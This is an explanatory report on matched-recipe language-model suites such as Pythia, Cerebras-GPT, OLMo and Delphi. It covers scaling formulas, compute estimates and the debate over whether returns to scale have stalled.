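# Matched-recipe model suites as evidence on returns to scale

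## What a matched-recipe suite is and what it can test

A matched-recipe model suite is a set of language models of many different sizes that a developer trains on the same data and in the same way. Because the models differ in little besides scale, researchers can attribute differences in their performance to scale. This makes the suites useful in the dispute over whether training ever larger models still brings worthwhile gains or whether developers have reached what commentators often call a "wall".

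Comparing released models reveals little about returns to scale, because they differ in many ways besides size. Suppose one company's model is ten times larger than a rival's but scores hardly better on tests. The larger model may also have had poorer training data, an older architecture or a badly chosen training method, any of which could have cancelled the benefit of its size. Its scores are therefore weak evidence that increasing scale no longer helps. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how 92 openly available models, ranging from 11 million to 110 billion parameters, scored on 12 benchmarks. Adding the make-up of the training data and details of the architecture improved the predictions by 3 to 28% over those based on scale alone.

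Industry-wide trends have the same defect. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and traced it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. A trend line cannot separate the effect of this change in method from the effect of growth in scale.

### Loss, training compute and recipe

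A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program runs the model on a large amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability.

Loss is the average error in these predictions. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, so lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and one that always gave it one eighth would have a loss of 2.08. Some laboratories instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats the two as equivalent.

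Pretraining loss has two limitations as a measure of capability. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, in which laboratories reward models for solving problems or writing working code. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that different data sets and tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) give different scores, which makes losses hard to compare between model families. The second problem does not arise within a matched suite, provided every model is tested on the same text.

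Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run uses. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, and working out the adjustments costs about twice as much again. Take the largest model in the suite that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) presented in *Pythia*, with 12 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was about 6 × (12 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9), or 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

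The recipe is everything about a training run except its scale, including the data mixture, the type of architecture, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into adjustments), and the learning rate (the size of those adjustments) with its schedule over the run. *Predictable Scale* (2025) describes the loss for a fixed model family and data recipe as a single surface L(N, D), which gives the loss for every combination of model size N and training tokens D. Each recipe has its own surface, so comparing products from different companies means comparing points on different surfaces, whereas the models in a matched suite all lie on the same one.

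### The Hoffmann formula

The best-known description of such a surface comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, the unpredictability of text itself, which would remain even for an ideal predictor. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The two penalties sum to the reducible loss, the part that scale can remove. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

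For a model with 12 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.15 + 0.25, or about 2.09 nats. This figure is for the Hoffmann recipe; Pythia used different data and a different tokenizer. The table starts from this model and multiplies compute by ten at each step, raising parameters and tokens in equal proportion. Its losses are predictions from the formula.

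| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss (nats) | Reducible loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 × 10^22 | 12 billion | 300 billion | 2.09 | 0.40 | – |
| 2.2 × 10^23 | 38 billion | 950 billion | 1.97 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 2.2 × 10^24 | 120 billion | 3 trillion | 1.89 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 2.2 × 10^25 | 380 billion | 9.5 trillion | 1.83 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Returns to scale are the improvement from multiplying training compute by a given factor with the recipe held fixed. Here each tenfold increase removes about 29% of the remaining reducible loss. The proportion hardly changes, but the amount removed shrinks each time because less remains. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) already derived such diminishing returns from its fitted power laws. If the latest tenfold increase reduced loss by less than the one before, that alone is just what the formula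 predicts.

The constants are less certain than they look. Hoffmann and colleagues also used this fit to estimate how fast the best model size grows with compute. They gave the exponent a range of 0.454 to 0.455, which is remarkably narrow for a few hundred training runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the data, challenged the confidence intervals. What follows depends more on the shape of the curve than on the exact values of its constants.

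In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) found that better architectures and optimizers lowered the curve of error against data size but did not change its steepness. They trained models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on successively larger slices of a data set, each about twice the size of the last. If their finding held generally, two recipes would give parallel curves, and a recipe only 0.12 nats worse would hide the entire gain from the first tenfold increase in the table. However, in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to 485 published models and found that model families do differ in how they scale, though often so little that a curve from one family helps to predict another.

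### Compute-optimal and overtrained models

A developer can use a given amount of compute to train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. To find the best balance, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, in what researchers call IsoFLOP runs. At each budget, loss first falls as model size increases, because the smallest models are too small, and then rises, because the largest are trained on too little text. The model with the lowest loss is compute-optimal for that budget.

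The valleys showed that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion, whereas earlier work had favoured putting most of the extra compute into model size. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the optimum was about 20 billion tokens, hence the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the rule at a much larger scale with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, against 60.0% for Gopher. If scale were measured by parameter count alone, this comparison would suggest that a fourfold increase made models worse.

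Many developers now deliberately overtrain their models, using more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model costs less to run once it has users. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, which leaves out the cost of use. In the Hoffmann formula, more tokens don't reduce the part of the loss due to limited model size, so a model with 12 billion parameters can never get below 1.84 nats, however much text it is trained on. As a developer adds text at a fixed size, the gains shrink toward zero, while a larger model could still improve.

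### Three meanings of "wall"

People who say that AI has hit a wall may mean any of three things, and they call for different evidence.

Loss may stop falling as compute increases, either because the model has reached the irreducible loss or because something in the recipe has failed. Hestness and colleagues expected learning curves to end in such a flat region. Under the Hoffmann formula, that region is a long way off, since even the loss in the last row of the table is 0.14 nats above the irreducible loss. Loss is also still falling at OpenAI. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate from OpenAI's published figures that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. These rates do not measure returns to scale, because they are per calendar year and the recipe changed along with the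 compute over that period.

Loss may also keep falling, but more slowly than the fitted curve predicts. Detecting this requires a forecast. If the formula predicts that ten times the compute will reduce loss by 0.12 nats, and a run under the same recipe reduces it by only 0.05, returns have fallen short. Gains that shrink from 0.12 to 0.08 to 0.06 may look similar on a chart, but they are not a shortfall if the curve predicts exactly those values.

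Loss may also fall as predicted while the model gets no better at anything people want from it. For example, a model could get better at predicting the phrasing of web pages but no better at arithmetic. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* left open whether lower loss would bring better performance on language tasks. Comparing products does not settle this either. According to Anthropic figures reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its o3 but scored 137 against 149 on an internal index of capability. Because o3 is a reasoning model and owes much of its score to reinforcement learning, the comparison does not show how much GPT-4.5 gained from its lower loss.

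### Designed and natural experiments

In a designed experiment, researchers train models specifically to compare them, and vary only scale. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) notes that such suites are scarce outside English. Studies that use mixed models instead confound the effect of scale with those of architecture, data and tokenizer. To avoid this, the paper trains five models, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese.

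A natural experiment uses models built for another purpose. Companies often release a product in several sizes to suit different budgets, and the sizes may happen to share a recipe. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) arranges such products in a grid of family by size and estimates the effect of scale within each family, assuming that architecture, tokenizer and pretraining data stay the same. That assumption may be wrong if, for instance, the company trained the small models to imitate the large one and didn't say so. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) more cautiously calls its comparisons between families "observational" and keeps Pythia as the "controlled causal anchor".

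The designed suite is much better for answering both questions about loss. Its makers can measure every member's loss on the same text, fit a curve to the smaller members and check whether the largest falls on it. This check needs more than three models, because a simple curve of loss against compute has three adjustable constants and can usually pass through three points exactly. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reports that open model families typically come in three to five sizes. A single run may also fall slightly above the curve by chance. Choshen and colleagues found that runs differing only in their random starting point vary enough that several small models can sometimes improve a forecast more than one large one.

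Product families provide more evidence about usefulness, since they include larger and more capable models and anyone can test them on tasks. The results vary by family. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, found that the Qwen 3 models gained 20.8 percentage points in Arabic between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters but only 1.9 points between 8 and 32 billion. It interpreted this as a sign of diminishing returns within a fixed architecture and training distribution. On the same Arabic test, however, the Gemma 3 models improved fairly steadily from chance at 270 million parameters to 70.1% at 27 billion, above the largest Qwen model's 67.4%. Qwen's scores had therefore not reached the test's ceiling, and the flattening may be due more to Qwen's recipe than to scale. Ruan and colleagues studied many more families and found that a general measure of capability rose almost linearly with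 the logarithm of training compute within each family whose recipe was controlled. Neither result shows whether Qwen's loss was still following its scaling curve when its Arabic scores levelled off. Checking that would require the losses of all the Qwen models on the same text and a record of how each was trained.

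## The main suites and what each holds fixed

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built Pythia so that anyone could look up how each model in the suite was trained. Other suites are also open but increase scale in different ways. A larger run can use more parameters (N), more tokens (D) or both, and this choice determines which part of the loss surface L(N, D) researchers can map.

### More parameters, same text

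Pythia comes in eight sizes: 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and 1, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. Biderman and colleagues trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy of the Pile without its near-duplicate documents. The Pile is a collection of English text from 22 sources, including books, scientific papers and computer code.

All 16 models trained on about 300 billion tokens, in batches of about 2.1 million. The full Pile has 334 billion tokens, so the first set made slightly less than one pass through it. The deduplicated copy has only 207 billion, so the second set made about one and a half passes. Within each set, every model trained on the same text in the same order, so at step 50,000, for example, the smallest and largest models had trained on the same documents.

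The team also saved 154 checkpoints, or snapshots, of each model: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Software released with the models reconstructs the contents of each batch, so a researcher who notices a change between two checkpoints can look up the text the model was trained on in between.

Biderman and colleagues wanted to study how language models develop during training and how that development changes with size. They needed public models and data, documented training with frequent checkpoints, and a consistent design across several orders of magnitude in size. No existing suite met all these conditions. Meta's OPT, for instance, had nine models with up to 175 billion parameters, but as few as two checkpoints for some.

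The team chose consistency over performance where the two conflicted. It used the same batch size for every model, although this was four to eight times the usual size for models below 1 billion parameters. It also ran two kinds of layer in parallel in every model, a design commonly recommended only for models above 6 billion parameters. The team expected these choices to hurt the small models, but found that they performed about as well as OPT models of the same size.

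The peak learning rate and the models' proportions do change with size. The learning rate falls from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the two largest. The model with 410 million parameters has 24 layers, while the one with 1 billion has 16 layers that are twice as wide.

The range of sizes in the Pythia suite depends on whether the count includes embeddings, the parameters that only translate between tokens and the numbers the model works with. Embeddings make up most of the smallest model, which has 19 million other parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the total parameter count rises about 170-fold, but the count without embeddings rises about 600-fold. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving embeddings out for most analyses.

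Since D is the same for every finished Pythia model, only the A/N^α term of the Hoffmann formula changes between them. Tokens per parameter fall from about 4,300 in the smallest model to 25 in the largest, so the small models are heavily overtrained and the largest is close to compute-optimal. A curve through the eight final losses describes what a bigger model gains from the same text, rather than what a developer gains by spending a growing budget optimally.

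Few users of Pythia have needed such a curve. Biderman and colleagues themselves repeated the last 7% and the last 21% of training with most pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced gender bias on a benchmark. They also found that a passage's position in the training data did not affect whether a model memorized it. How often terms appeared in the data correlated with accuracy on tasks involving them only after 65,000 steps, and mainly in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters.

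EleutherAI trained two more models after Biderman and colleagues published their paper, and researchers still use the Pythia suite. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) compares the internal states of Pythia models of several sizes. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) studies Pythia alongside OLMo models and ten Stanford versions of GPT-2, five at each of two sizes, with different random starting points. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fits power laws to the Pythia models' widths and depths and uses them to design new models of any requested size.

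### More parameters and more text

Cerebras Systems, a maker of AI chips, released a suite with almost the same range of sizes as Pythia but set the amount of training data differently. In *Cerebras-GPT*, Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023) trained seven models on the Pile, each with about 20 tokens per parameter. The smallest has 111 million parameters and was trained on 2.2 billion tokens, while the largest has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 257 billion tokens.

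Training compute rises about 15,000-fold across the Cerebras-GPT suite, against about 170-fold across Pythia. The largest models in the two suites took nearly equal compute, but smaller Pythia models took more than Cerebras models of similar size. Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model took 6.1 × 10^21 FLOP, more than five times as much as the 2.7-billion-parameter Cerebras model. Because every Cerebras model is roughly compute-optimal, that suite gives a more direct measure of returns to scale than Pythia does.

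However, it holds less of the training procedure fixed. Across the suite, the batch size grows from 246,000 tokens to 2.2 million, and the peak learning rate falls from 0.0006 to 0.00012. The learning rate then declines linearly in four of the models and follows a cosine curve in the other three. The team also changed the largest model's batch size partway through its run, after noticing a growing gap between the loss on training text and the loss on text held back for testing.

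Dey and colleagues had trouble predicting good settings for each size, so they also trained five models, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, using maximal update parameterization. This method adjusts each layer's initial weights and learning rate according to the model's width, so that settings tuned on a small model also suit a larger one. The team tuned a model with 40 million parameters and carried its settings over to all five.

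### Dividing a fixed budget

Pythia and Cerebras-GPT each follow a single path across the loss surface, whereas IsoFLOP runs cover a wider area of it. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models this way, with budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. They trained the same 85 designs on each of three corpora: one of openly licensed and public-domain text, one of filtered web pages, and one that mixes web pages with versions rewritten by a language model. Readers can compare the three sets to check whether a pattern depends on the data.

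All 255 models use the architecture of Qwen 3, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Tuning each one separately would have cost too much, so Held and colleagues derived the settings from formulas. The learning rate, for example, is

η = η_base × √B / d,

where B is the batch size and d the width of the model. Doubling the width halves the learning rate, and quadrupling the batch size doubles it. The batch size in turn comes from the number of tokens, so that most runs take about 65,000 steps. In this suite the rule stays fixed while the values change, which satisfies the definition of a matched recipe as long as the rule works equally well at every size.

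As an exception, Held and colleagues lowered the batch size of any run whose formula gave a learning rate of 0.01 or more, because rates that high made the loss jump during training. This mostly affected small models trained on a great deal of text, which are probably not tuned as well as the rest. The effect on the estimated optimum should be small, because such models are rarely the best use of a budget.

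Marin, the same open research project, later built Delphi, which uses one recipe for budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Its largest run trained a model with 25 billion parameters (Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*) on 628 billion tokens (*Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math*, the card of a model derived from it). *DataDecide* (2025) compares the most corpora, 25, using models of 14 sizes, because it was designed to help choose training data with small experiments.

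### Varying the shape of the model

Two models with the same number of parameters can have different shapes, such as many narrow layers or a few wide ones. Most suites change width and depth together, so researchers can't separate their effects. *Gemstones*, by McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, varies them independently in 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters. The suite covers 11 widths and 18 depths, from 3 to 80 layers. At the larger sizes, for example, it has one model of conventional shape, one unusually wide and one unusually deep.

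Each model was trained on 350 billion tokens of Dolma, an open corpus that is still available, unlike the Pile, which was taken down because of copyright.

Gemstones also varies the learning-rate schedule. Most developers lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, and the loss usually drops as they do. A checkpoint from the middle of such a run comes before this drop, so it is a poor substitute for a finished run of that length. McLeish and colleagues instead kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. They took a checkpoint every 10 billion tokens, up to 100 billion, and trained each one for a further 10% of its tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero. Each branch amounts to a complete shorter run but needs only a fraction of the compute. In another set of runs, they trained all the models for 100 billion tokens at half the usual learning rate.

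Shape and schedule vary by design in this suite. A researcher can hold them fixed by choosing a subset of the models, or compare subsets to see how much a fitted curve depends on them.

### Open families built to perform well

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes the data, code, logs and checkpoints of its OLMo models. The larger OLMo runs use far more compute than the suites above, but the institute aimed to produce strong models and changed the recipe between sizes when that seemed useful.

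*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) gives details for models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 4.05, 5.6 and 6.6 trillion tokens respectively. The team also trained a 1-billion-parameter model. The peak learning rate rises from 0.0003 for the 7-billion model to 0.0009 for the 13-billion, then falls to 0.0006 for the 32-billion. The 32-billion model uses a less resource-intensive form of attention (the mechanism by which a model relates the tokens of a text to one another) than the 7- and 13-billion models. The batch size doubles between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The team planned the 7-billion run for 5 trillion tokens and stopped it after about 4 trillion, but let the 13-billion run finish.

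The models' training data also differ. All three share a pretraining mixture of about 3.9 trillion tokens, but the two larger ones repeat part of it to reach their token totals. A shorter stage follows, with better web pages and synthetic mathematics problems. For this stage, Walsh and colleagues trained several copies of each model and averaged their parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model is the average of three copies, each trained on 50 billion tokens. Each larger model is the average of four copies, three trained on 100 billion tokens and one on 300 billion. Some of the larger models' advantage in mathematics could therefore come from the extra data they saw in this stage.

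Olmo 3 has only two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters, which is too few to test a curve. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining the smaller model on 5.93 trillion tokens and the larger on 5.5 trillion, so the two are closer in data than their OLMo 2 counterparts. But they again use different types of attention, and the larger model received twice as much training on long documents, 100 billion tokens against 50 billion. The institute has built a separate ladder of small models for forecasting.

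The table compares these designs, using M for million, B for billion and T for trillion. Compute figures marked "6ND" are estimates calculated here as 6 × parameters × tokens. The estimate for Gemstones is the roughest, because McLeish and colleagues found this formula inaccurate for extreme model shapes and wrote their own method for counting compute.

| Suite | Year | Number of sizes | Size range | Tokens per model | Compute of largest run (FLOP) | What varies besides size |
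|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2023 | 8 | 70M–12B | 300B | 2.2 × 10^22 (6ND) | Learning rate, proportions; two versions of the Pile |
| Cerebras-GPT | 2023 | 7 | 111M–13B | 2.2B–257B | 2.3 × 10^22 | Tokens, batch size, learning rate and its schedule |
| OLMo 2 | 2025 | 4 | 1B–32B | 4.05T–6.6T (7B–32B) | 1.3 × 10^24 | Tokens, learning rate, schedule, batch size, attention, second-stage data |
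| DataDecide | 2025 | 14 | 4M–1B | Up to 100B | 6 × 10^20 (6ND) | Tokens; 25 corpora |
| Gemstones | 2025 | 5 size groups, 22 models | 50M–2B | 350B | 4.2 × 10^21 (6ND) | Width and depth; learning rate and schedule in extra runs |
| IsoFLOP suite of Held and colleagues | 2025 | 85 models per corpus | Widths of 512–4,096 | Set by budget and size | 10^20 | Tokens, batch size and learning rate by formula; three corpora |
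| Olmo 3 | 2025 | 2 | 7B and 32B | 5.93T and 5.5T | 1.1 × 10^24 (6ND) | Tokens, attention, long-document training |
| Delphi | 2026 | Several per budget | Up to 25B | Up to about 600B | 10^23 | Tokens; learning rate by formula |

### Llama, Qwen and Gemma as natural experiments

The Allen Institute documents where its models depart from a common recipe, so researchers can account for the differences. Commercial developers disclose less, and outsiders often have to work out from scattered figures whether two model sizes share a recipe.

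Meta's Llama is the best known of these families. Its first generation had four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and *LLaMA* (2023) describes the training data as entirely public. The number of training tokens was not the same for every size. *From Words to Watts* (2023) gives 1.4 trillion for the largest model, while Dey and colleagues say the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on four times as many tokens as their own model, or about 1 trillion.

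The Llama 3.1 models are more closely matched. They have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (*Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models*, 2025). Walsh and colleagues list the training compute of the two smaller models as 7.2 × 10^23 and 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing each figure by six times the model's parameter count gives about 15 trillion tokens for both. As in Pythia, the larger model therefore has more parameters but trains on the same amount of text. Researchers can't extend the series with older models because Llama 2 used a different data mixture and tokenizer (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

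Google trained its larger Gemma models on more tokens. In Gemma 2, the model with 9 billion parameters was trained on about 8 trillion tokens and the one with 27 billion on about 13 trillion. In Gemma 3, the model with 1 billion parameters was trained on about 2 trillion tokens and the one with 27 billion on about 14 trillion. Differences in performance within each generation therefore should not be attributed entirely to model size. Unequal token counts do not by themselves invalidate a comparison, because training compute accounts for both parameters and tokens, and Cerebras-GPT increases both by design.

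The calculation is not possible for Qwen 2.5 because Alibaba says only that it used at most 18 trillion tokens and has declined to give the number for each size. Walsh and colleagues have to assume the maximum, and their two tables give different figures for the 32-billion model, 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Only the higher figure is consistent with 18 trillion tokens. If Alibaba trained the small models on fewer tokens, their true compute is lower than the published estimates.

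Differences in training after pretraining can also leave models unmatched. Walsh and colleagues tested the chat versions of several Llama models on MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama 3.1 scored 42.5 at 8 billion parameters and 56.2 at 70 billion. Llama 3.3, which also has 70 billion parameters and which they list with the same pretraining compute, scored 71.8. The gain from Llama 3.1 to 3.3 at 70 billion parameters was larger than the gain from a nearly ninefold increase in size. To study returns to pretraining, researchers need the base models, which have not had this later training.

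Even base models may not be independent of one another. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to reproduce the probabilities a larger one gives to every possible next token. The small model learns more per token this way than from the text alone, which shows only the token that came next. In pruning, a developer removes parts of a trained model and trains what is left. Meta made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models by pruning the 8-billion Llama 3.1 model and distilling from both that model and the 70-billion one. Google distilled the smaller Gemma 2 models but not the 27-billion one, and distilled every size of Gemma 3.

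A model derived from a larger one benefits from compute not counted in its own total. Walsh and colleagues list the smallest Llama 3.2 model at 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used to train the 8-billion-parameter model it came from. On a chart of performance against compute, the smaller model will look unusually efficient, and the performance gain from moving to an ordinary larger model will look correspondingly small.

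Alibaba distilled the smaller Qwen 3 models after pretraining, so their base versions avoid this problem. But Ettinger and colleagues point out that Alibaba has not released a base version of the 32-billion-parameter model. Outsiders therefore cannot compare base models for the step from 8 to 32 billion parameters, where Qwen's Arabic analogy scores levelled off.

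## Three readings of what the suites show

Few people dispute that loss falls steadily as compute rises within these suites, but there is disagreement about what this means for the supposed wall. Some treat the steady curves as good evidence that returns to scale have not broken down. Others answer that steady returns can still be poor. A third group doubts that runs of this size can settle anything about the leading laboratories' models.

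### Returns are smooth and predictable

William Held and the Marin Community make the boldest version of this claim in "Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit", their account of Delphi. They trained small models using a rule that turns any compute budget into a full model configuration, then fitted a scaling law to the results. Their preregistered forecast came within 0.2% of the largest run's final loss. Because the rule had already fixed the large model's settings, the team had little room to adjust them to make the loss match the forecast.

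The early scaling-law papers showed that loss followed a power law in each of model size, data and compute, as long as the other two were not limiting. *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, a guide to this literature, describes the experiments, which used models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and between 22 million and 23 billion tokens.

That condition matters because a shortage can produce a plateau even when the scaling law holds. Suppose a developer starts with 12 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens and spends all further compute on parameters. By the Hoffmann formula, the first tenfold increase lowers loss by 0.08 nats and the second by only 0.04. A developer who divides the same compute between parameters and text lowers loss by 0.12 and then 0.08 nats. Someone who saw only the first developer's models might mistake the shortage of text for a failure of scaling.

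Test scores can also stay flat while a model improves. The Marin Community reports that accuracy on its benchmarks stays near chance below about 10^21 FLOP, even as the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Scores can also flatten near the top of a test, where strong models have few questions left to get right. On this reading, a flat stretch among public models is a reason to check the data, the recipe and the test before attributing it to scale.

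Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, adds that people may have overlooked pretraining because it was "boring" and reinforcement learning got most of the attention. Raschka cites OpenAI's loss curve, which is evidence against a complete halt in pretraining progress, but would like to see it plotted against training FLOP instead of dates.

The absence of a published break is weaker evidence than Marin's successful forecast. Marin tested only one recipe, up to 10^23 FLOP. We can extend the result to suites in general only by relying on the lack of reported failures, and teams usually repair a large run that goes wrong. Dey and colleagues did this when they changed the batch size of the largest Cerebras-GPT model partway through training. A suite's curve can therefore be smooth partly because its makers intervened.

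### Smooth returns can still be poor

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that the curves are smooth but denies that they are good news. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he starts with the charts that laboratories use to advertise progress. One from OpenAI shows its reasoning model o1 improving steadily on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, as compute increases. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so the straight line means that each further gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last. When a method needs exponentially more compute for linear gains, computer scientists usually take that as a sign of brute force.

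Ord then turns to the charts in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, where both axes are logarithmic. In the paper's fitted law, loss falls as the 0.050 power of compute, so halving the loss, from 6 to 3, takes 20 doublings of compute, or about a million times as much. Halving the loss takes 11 doublings if a developer adds only data, and 13 if they add only parameters. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Ord said that developers had already achieved one such halving, that another would take a million times more compute, and that after that "probably it's game over".

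Ord thinks better algorithms do not change this picture much. He cites estimates by Epoch AI that training compute was growing fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three. Better algorithms lower the starting amount of compute, but the amount needed still rises just as steeply with each further improvement, which fits what Hestness and colleagues found.

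#### How much compute halves the loss

Ord's factor of a million applies to total loss, under a formula with no irreducible part. Under the Hoffmann formula, no amount of compute could halve a loss of 2.09 nats, because 1.69 nats of it are irreducible. A more useful question is how much compute it takes to halve the reducible loss.

The answer follows from the formula's two exponents, α = 0.34 for parameters and β = 0.28 for tokens. With a fixed budget C = 6ND, a developer gets the lowest loss where shifting a little compute from parameters to text, or back, brings no further gain. At that point α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β, so the two penalties keep a constant ratio as the budget grows. The best N then grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Substituting these into the penalties gives

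reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.0952/0.62) ≈ C^(−0.154).

Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30% (10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70). Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.154) ≈ 90).

At the compute of the largest Pythia model, 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, the formula gives a reducible loss of 0.40 nats. Reaching 0.20 takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the largest OLMo 2 run. Reaching 0.10 takes about 1.8 × 10^26, close to frontier compute in 2026, and reaching 0.05 takes about 1.6 × 10^28. If compute grows fourfold a year, each halving takes a little over three years. If the threefold yearly gain from algorithms counts as extra compute, each halving takes less than two years.

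These returns are much better than one halving per millionfold increase, though each halving still takes a lot more compute. Ord argues that the Hoffmann results make matters worse, because their curve of loss against compute bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes. A constant floor in the loss produces this bend. Subtracting the floor of 1.69 nats gives a straight line that is steeper than Ord's. Ord's objection therefore counts this floor against the models, although no predictor could remove it if the formula is right.

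The factor of 90 is only a rough guide. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted the same type of formula to 117 runs on computer code and found exponents of 0.485 and 0.298, which imply that halving the reducible loss takes about 43 times the compute. Another formula, Farseer, fitted those runs slightly better, with a mean error of 0.82% against 1.03%, and gave an irreducible loss of zero. The estimate of how much loss can still be removed therefore depends on the formula.

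The Hoffmann formula's error can also be large relative to the gains from more compute. *Skaling* (2026) tested several formulas on 112 high-compute runs held out of the fit. Near the compute-optimal balance, the Hoffmann formula was off by 3.47% on average, and the paper's own formula by 0.88%. On a loss of 2 nats, 3.47% is about 0.07 nats, roughly the reduction from a tenfold increase in compute at the scale of the largest open runs.

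#### Whether small falls in loss matter

Ord's case becomes stronger if lower loss does not reliably make models more useful. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* argues that even when a trend extrapolates well, its effect on behaviour is unclear. Lourie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found predictable gains on tasks in only a minority of cases. Held and colleagues also warn that tests on pooled text give clean trends by averaging over very different groups, which hides the gaps between them. Some abilities can therefore improve quickly while others barely change, even when the average trend is smooth.

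The main reply is that a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability. Each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 70 times the compute, and Ord agrees that each brought a very perceptible leap. By the Hoffmann exponents, a 70-fold increase in compute removes about 48% of the reducible loss, so one GPT generation corresponds roughly to one near-halving. The recipes changed too, so the leaps were not due to scale alone. Ord responds that anyone would hope for a perceptible improvement after increasing resources 70-fold.

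*Scaling laws vs individual differences* suggests that a model has to learn ever subtler patterns to keep reducing its loss, and that each unit of improvement may make many more tasks solvable than the one before. Suppose each doubling of the parameter count lowers loss by a fixed amount, and each such drop multiplies the number of solvable tasks by a fixed factor. The number of solvable tasks then grows as a power of the parameter count. If the factor is two, it grows in direct proportion to the parameter count, and the diminishing returns disappear.

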